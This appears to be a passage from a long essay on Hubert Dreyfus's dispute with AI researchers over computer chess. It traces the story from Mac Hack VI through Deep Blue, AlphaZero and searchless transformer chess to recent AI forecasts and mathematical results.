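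Papert was less thorough in defending Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping silent while their program lost, and had said that a 1962 article by Simon gave the impression that the chess forecast had almost come true. Papert replied that the article was about people who followed written rules to find checkmates, and that four months later the three men published a frank account of how badly programs played. Dreyfus himself quotes that account. This answers the complaint about the article, but Papert does not explain why the three men had published nothing about their difficulties in the years before it.

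### Dreyfus's answer in 1972

Dreyfus expanded his paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In the acknowledgements he thanked Papert and others, saying that without their help the book would have been easier to read "but also easier to dismiss". Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist, wrote the preface. Papert had mocked his praise for Dreyfus's "penetrating analysis". In the preface, Oettinger complained that Dreyfus's targets had "simply shouted loud" at his earlier work instead of correcting its mistakes and learning from the rest.

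In the introduction Dreyfus repeats the story of the ten-year-old, then discusses his own defeat, calling himself a "rank amateur". In an endnote he repeats his defence to SIGART, this time specifying that no program could yet beat an amateur in 1965. The chess coach who annotated the game gives page references for all three passages.

Dreyfus's answer is consistent, because his loss to a program in 1967 does not falsify a statement about the programs of 1965. By calling himself a rank amateur, he also makes the program's victory look smaller, and the moves seem to support that description.

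But this defence protects only the sentence. Dreyfus's theory was about the future of digital computers, and Mac Hack VI ran on one. He had reasoned that "current difficulties" suggested a boundary close by. If those difficulties were only a fact about 1965, as he now insisted, they were poor evidence for a lasting boundary. Within two years a program had overcome the worst of them. To answer SIGART, he had to treat the weakness of the early programs as temporary, but to support his theory he had to treat it as a sign of a permanent limit.

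In the 1972 introduction, Dreyfus accepts that a digital computer can in principle reproduce any process that someone can turn into a series of exact instructions. Greenblatt had done this for chess at the level of a weak tournament player. To show that stronger play needed another kind of computer, Dreyfus had to explain why play above some level could not be reduced to such instructions. He attempted this in his 1965 argument about the notion of danger, but he did not establish where that level was.

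Dreyfus's defeat had no bearing on his account of human players. Mac Hack VI examined far more positions than a person does, so its success is no evidence that people choose their moves in the same way. Dreyfus could still say that people zero in and machines count out, but he could no longer cite the weak play of chess programs as proof that counting out had nearly reached its limit.

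## How the episode has been used since 1972

### How the story changed

The familiar version of the story merges two separate events. A ten-year-old beat the Newell, Shaw and Simon program in 1960, as Dreyfus reported in 1965, and Mac Hack VI beat Dreyfus in 1967. In the merged version, Dreyfus declares that no computer can beat a ten-year-old at chess and then loses to a computer.

It took some time for the two games to be merged into one story. In 1967 a magazine summed up Dreyfus's answer to Simon as "can't, and won't", which turned a description of existing programs into a forecast. A reviewer of Dreyfus's 1972 book in The New York Review of Books still treated the two games separately, and thought the child's win "even less interesting" than Dreyfus's own defeat. Much later, the online article *MacHack Attack* turned the child's win into a general claim about what programs could do.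 That makes a better story, because Dreyfus's own loss to Mac Hack VI then refutes the claim.

Dreyfus also revised the history in his own favour. In his introduction to the 1979 edition, reprinted in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus 1992), he says that specialised programs had succeeded in exactly the areas where the first edition had predicted progress, and he includes chess among those areas. But in 1965 he had grouped chess with natural language, as activities in which significant developments would have to wait for a different kind of computer. By 1979 his chart separated the two, with chess as an area where the programmer can settle in advance what is relevant and language as one where deciding what is relevant is the whole problem.

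### Northwestern's program and full-width search

Chess programs improved a great deal between those two versions of the chart. In the 1970s the programmers at Northwestern University switched from selective to full-width search. Their program CHESS 4.5 won all five of its games in the Class B section of an American championship in July 1976. In February 1977 it won the Minnesota Open against experts and strong Class A players. Class B ratings run from 1600 to 1799 and expert ratings start at 2000, so CHESS 4.5 was playing well above Mac Hack VI's official rating of 1529.

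Dreyfus put CHESS 4.5's search at about 3 million positions. With 30 legal moves at every ply and perfect alpha-beta pruning, a full-width search has to score 53,999 final positions to look six plies ahead and 836,999 to look seven. Three million was therefore enough for either depth even with somewhat imperfect move ordering. A full-width search doesn't need a plausible move generator to discard moves, so it can't exclude a queen sacrifice within its search depth just because the move looks bad.

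In 1965 Dreyfus had said that heuristics either threw out good moves or let the search tree grow exponentially. Northwestern's programmers let the tree grow, and in 1979 he called the results impressive and unexpected. He accepted that a world champion program was possible in principle, but still thought computers were near a limit. He wrote that computers and masters could both look about six or seven plies ahead, and that computers could not go much further without better heuristics. He expected that "in every area where expertise is based on experience" some experts would keep beating the best programs.

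This was his second forecast of a nearby limit in chess, and it had the same weakness as the first. Computing power was growing exponentially, so programs could keep searching deeper even though the search tree grows exponentially with depth. Each extra ply multiplies the work of a well-ordered search by about 5.5, the square root of 30. If computers double in speed every two years, they become about a thousand times faster in twenty years, which is enough for four more plies.

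Dreyfus also revised his account of zeroing in, which he now thought inadequate because it ignored the thousands of games that masters play and study. In the new account, a master sees the current position as similar to earlier ones and so knows which parts of it matter. Dreyfus argued that a program could not calculate this from the placement of the pieces. White's advanced pieces might be overextended in one game and part of a sound attack on the king in another, depending on White's long-range strategy.

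This has some support as a description of people. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict people's moves, and the predictions improved substantially when the networks also received the seven previous positions, as one would expect if people follow plans. But the best move in chess depends only on the current position and a few facts about the past, such as whether castling is still legal and whether the position has occurred before, so a program can play well without information about the plan that led to the position.

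### Deep Blue and learned evaluation

In 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Deep Blue combined a handwritten static evaluation with a deep alpha-beta search. In chess, its win ended Dreyfus's hope that some experts would stay ahead of computers.

According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), programs with handwritten evaluation could judge positions only as well as their designers understood chess. Neural networks, which adjust millions of internal numbers during training, removed that limit. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules alone and learned to judge positions by playing against itself. In a 100-game match described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it won 28 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program,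 and lost none. AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

AlphaZero brought selective search back. Its network ranked moves and scored positions, as Mac Hack VI's plausible move generator and static evaluation had done, and did both well enough for the program to win while searching almost 900 times fewer positions than its opponent. Dreyfus had been right that better judgement could replace much of the counting out of alternatives, but he had not expected a digital computer to supply that judgement.

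Stockfish's programmers later replaced its handwritten evaluation with a small neural network and kept alpha-beta search, and the program is still at the top. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its rating on a list of chess programs as 3652 in April 2026, against 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Ratings on that list come from games between programs, so they aren't directly comparable with Mac Hack VI's.

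### Playing without search

A more direct test of Dreyfus's distinction is to remove the search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million games people had played on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each move and produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

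The program has the network score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. It never examines the opponent's possible replies. Memorization can't explain the results, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the network's training data.

The largest version reached a blitz (very fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap: people resign lost positions while programs play on, programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the ratings may not be comparable because the two groups rarely play each other.

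Without search, the program also had trouble finishing games it was easily winning. Many moves had nearly the same score, so it switched between different ways of winning without finishing the game. The researchers fixed this by consulting Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent, so the program did use a little search in these games, but only where it was already winning.

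Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings run well above ratings from face-to-face tournaments, and that nobody has tested the networks at the slow time limits of serious chess. Their objection to the label is fair, but the networks are still far stronger than the amateurs of the 1967 dispute.

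Newer networks are even stronger. Monroe and colleagues built one rated 2374 when it chooses a move in a single pass and 2466 when it scores each legal move separately. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2299 on the same scale. Search still adds a lot. In the tests by Ruoss and colleagues, an earlier Leela network scored 2418 without search and 2858 with it. The newer design also added more than 100 points to Leela with search, and versions of Leela using it beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

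The implication for Dreyfus depends on what "zeroing in" means. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books had already noticed that Dreyfus used the term for two things. One was the ability to arrange a problem so that the solution is easy to find, which a machine might have. The other was the experience of seeing the board organise itself, which a machine might lack but would not obviously need.

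If "zeroing in" means an ability, digital computers now have it in chess. Miłosz and colleagues found that when Monroe and colleagues' network missed the solution to a puzzle, it had ranked the right move second 71 per cent of the time. Mac Hack VI's move generator had once ranked a winning queen sacrifice last among the legal moves. A network's playing strength is not evidence for or against its having the experience of zeroing in.

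These networks still depend on counting out that Stockfish did beforehand. The estimates used by Ruoss and colleagues would have taken one computer more than 24 years to produce. The networks may also do some counting out themselves. Miłosz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues that found signs of look-ahead inside a Leela network. Dreyfus had rejected the idea that people find good moves by fast unconscious counting, but something like it may be part of what looks like judgement at a glance in these networks.

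### Dreyfus and symbolic AI

By 1992 Dreyfus was writing far more about everyday understanding than about chess. He called symbolic AI, the attempt to produce intelligence by giving a computer facts and rules, a "degenerating research program". The philosopher Imre Lakatos used this term for an approach that begins with impressive results and then stalls when researchers extend it. Dreyfus also conceded that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible.

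Dreyfus's main example was Douglas Lenat's project to write down the millions of facts that make up common sense. Lenat had offered a test case: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." A reader takes "it" to mean the dog, but if the second sentence were "She smashed it," "it" would mean the window. Dreyfus thought that people understand this by imagining themselves in Mary's place, whereas a program would have to search its store of facts for the few relevant ones, and every fact Lenat added would make that search harder.

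There is a good case that Dreyfus was right about this. The language models that now handle such sentences learned from enormous amounts of text, without anyone writing out the facts for them. In the late 1980s he and his brother also defended neural networks as an alternative. Their paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* describes how researchers had abandoned that approach by 1970, partly because of a book by Papert and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky.

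Minsky and Papert had proved that networks with a single layer could not do certain simple tasks without becoming absurdly large. They had no such proof for networks with more layers, only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", though they called it an important question for research. A year earlier, Papert had attacked Dreyfus for treating the difficulties of a few programs as a limit on what programs could do. Papert's own guess about neural networks had no better basis, and the networks that evaluate chess positions today have many layers.

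Defenders of the AI researchers usually reply that all these successes came on digital computers, the kind of machine Dreyfus had thought unsuitable. In 1992 he argued that a computer simulating a neural network is not working as a symbol system. That may be true, but it narrows his claim from a kind of machine to one way of programming it. Two decades earlier, the reviewer in The New York Review of Books had pointed out that a digital computer can imitate any other kind of machine that someone can describe precisely enough, as Dreyfus himself had mentioned.

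Chess is also a poor example of the failure of symbolic AI. Deep Blue, which used handwritten rules and search, beat the world champion five years after Dreyfus had declared that approach a dead end.

Dreyfus also did not foresee how far neural networks would go. In 1992 he wrote that they were probably just getting their "deserved chance to fail". He was more interested in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, and he praised a backgammon program that had learned this way. But he thought no one yet knew how to make a program give accurate values to situations unlike those it met in training, something AlphaZero did in chess 25 years later.

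He also asked whether a network that learned chess would pick out the features that masters think about. If it did, he said, it would have found the theory of chess that symbolic AI had looked for. Monroe and colleagues found features in one of their networks that correspond to forks, pins and other familiar ideas. But they had trained that network to predict human moves, so one would expect to find human ideas in it. The result also doesn't address Dreyfus's stricter test, which was whether networks trained from different starting points would all arrive at the same features.

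### How Simon's forecasts turned out

Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His prediction that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem took longer to come true, but by autumn 2026 computers had done so many times.

One example is a conjecture about quantum computers that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It implies that for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer has no enormous advantage over an ordinary one on most inputs. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that a startup called Physical Superintelligence obtained a proof with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. A proof checker confirmed it, and human experts have worked through it.

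In that case people had already guessed the theorem, so the machine only had to prove it. A result from later in November fits Simon's word "discover" better. Since the 1960s, computer scientists had wanted to know how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers must grow as the tables get bigger. Many were sure that the exponent for this growth was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes how OpenAI's system proved that it is exactly 9/4. The same post mentions an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which to Aaronson "already feels like last week's news".

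The forecasts about music and psychology are harder to score because Simon didn't say which critics had to accept the music or how to count theories in psychology.

Simon was right that computers would do these two things but badly wrong about when, and Dreyfus was right in 1965 that neither was close.

### Are present limits permanent?

People have used the episode to argue that critics of AI mistake present limits for permanent ones, then raise the standard once a machine passes it. Papert made the first of these criticisms in 1968. Dreyfus's later writing supports the second, at least for chess. In 1965 he complained that programs could not play even amateur chess, and in 1979, when they could beat experts, he pointed to the masters who were still ahead. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought Dreyfus wanted machines always to be as intelligent as people sometimes are, and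 called the demand "absurd".

Dreyfus's concern with everyday understanding predated his loss at chess, since he had already called natural language wholly intractable in his 1965 paper. He later changed his standard for chess but not for language.

Recent forecasts are better evidence for the lesson than one man's writing about one game. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions from the previous 18 months and found that most had expected slower progress than occurred. The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic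 than most, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

These were researchers and professional forecasters, mostly not hostile critics, and many of them made a milder form of Dreyfus's mistake by expecting progress to be slower than it was. Todd explains some of his own errors similarly. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

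Some critics do come closer to the Dreyfus of the legend. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, by the blogger danluu, checks Zitron's record. In November 2024 Zitron said that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that the big technology companies were turning to AI because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22 per cent in 2025. That forecast was about business, so its failure is weak evidence about what AI can do. But danluu's general rule is that people who call something impossible when it is already happening are probably wrong, and this applies to claims about AI's abilities too, including, by the end of 1967, the claim that a computer could not play amateur chess.

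The rule doesn't help with things that have not happened yet, and for those the optimists' record matters too. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18, at most three times as long. What Simon forecast in 1957 took four times as long as he said for chess and about seven times as long for mathematics. Todd's evidence covers only a year and a half, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

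### What does a win at chess prove?

The other lesson is that a win in a closed game is weak evidence of general intelligence. Dreyfus remains its best advocate. In 1979 he called chess "an ideal micro-world" because the only facts that matter are the type, colour and position of each piece, whereas in ordinary life almost anything might matter. To understand a chair, he argued, a person has to know about tables, tiredness, the way knees bend, and how to sit at a dinner or a job interview.

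The history after Mac Hack VI supports him on this. Programs became stronger than any human player at chess long before they could hold a conversation, and Deep Blue's victory did not help computers understand Lenat's sentence about the dog. Even Ruoss and colleagues treat chess as a closed domain in which machines have been superior for decades, with limited importance for the real world. A program can also be good with language but weak at chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in April 2026 that no language model was known to have reached competition level at chess by reasoning in words.

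A win is also better evidence about other tasks when the program's method is general, though the method still needs testing on them. Greenblatt's fifty heuristics applied only to chess, so Mac Hack VI's victories gave little reason to expect progress on language. AlphaZero's designers applied their learning method unchanged to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and AlphaZero beat the best program there too. The searchless chess networks use the same kind of transformer as the language models.

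Dreyfus's admirers sometimes overlook that even if success at chess doesn't show that computers can understand everyday life, it doesn't show that they can't. To show that, Dreyfus needed separate arguments, and the one about Lenat's facts applies only to programs that store knowledge as facts and rules. His broader claim was that understanding requires something like a human body and human feelings. Language models learned to interpret sentences like Lenat's without either, which counts against him if interpreting them correctly is enough for understanding, though Dreyfus would probably have said that it isn't.
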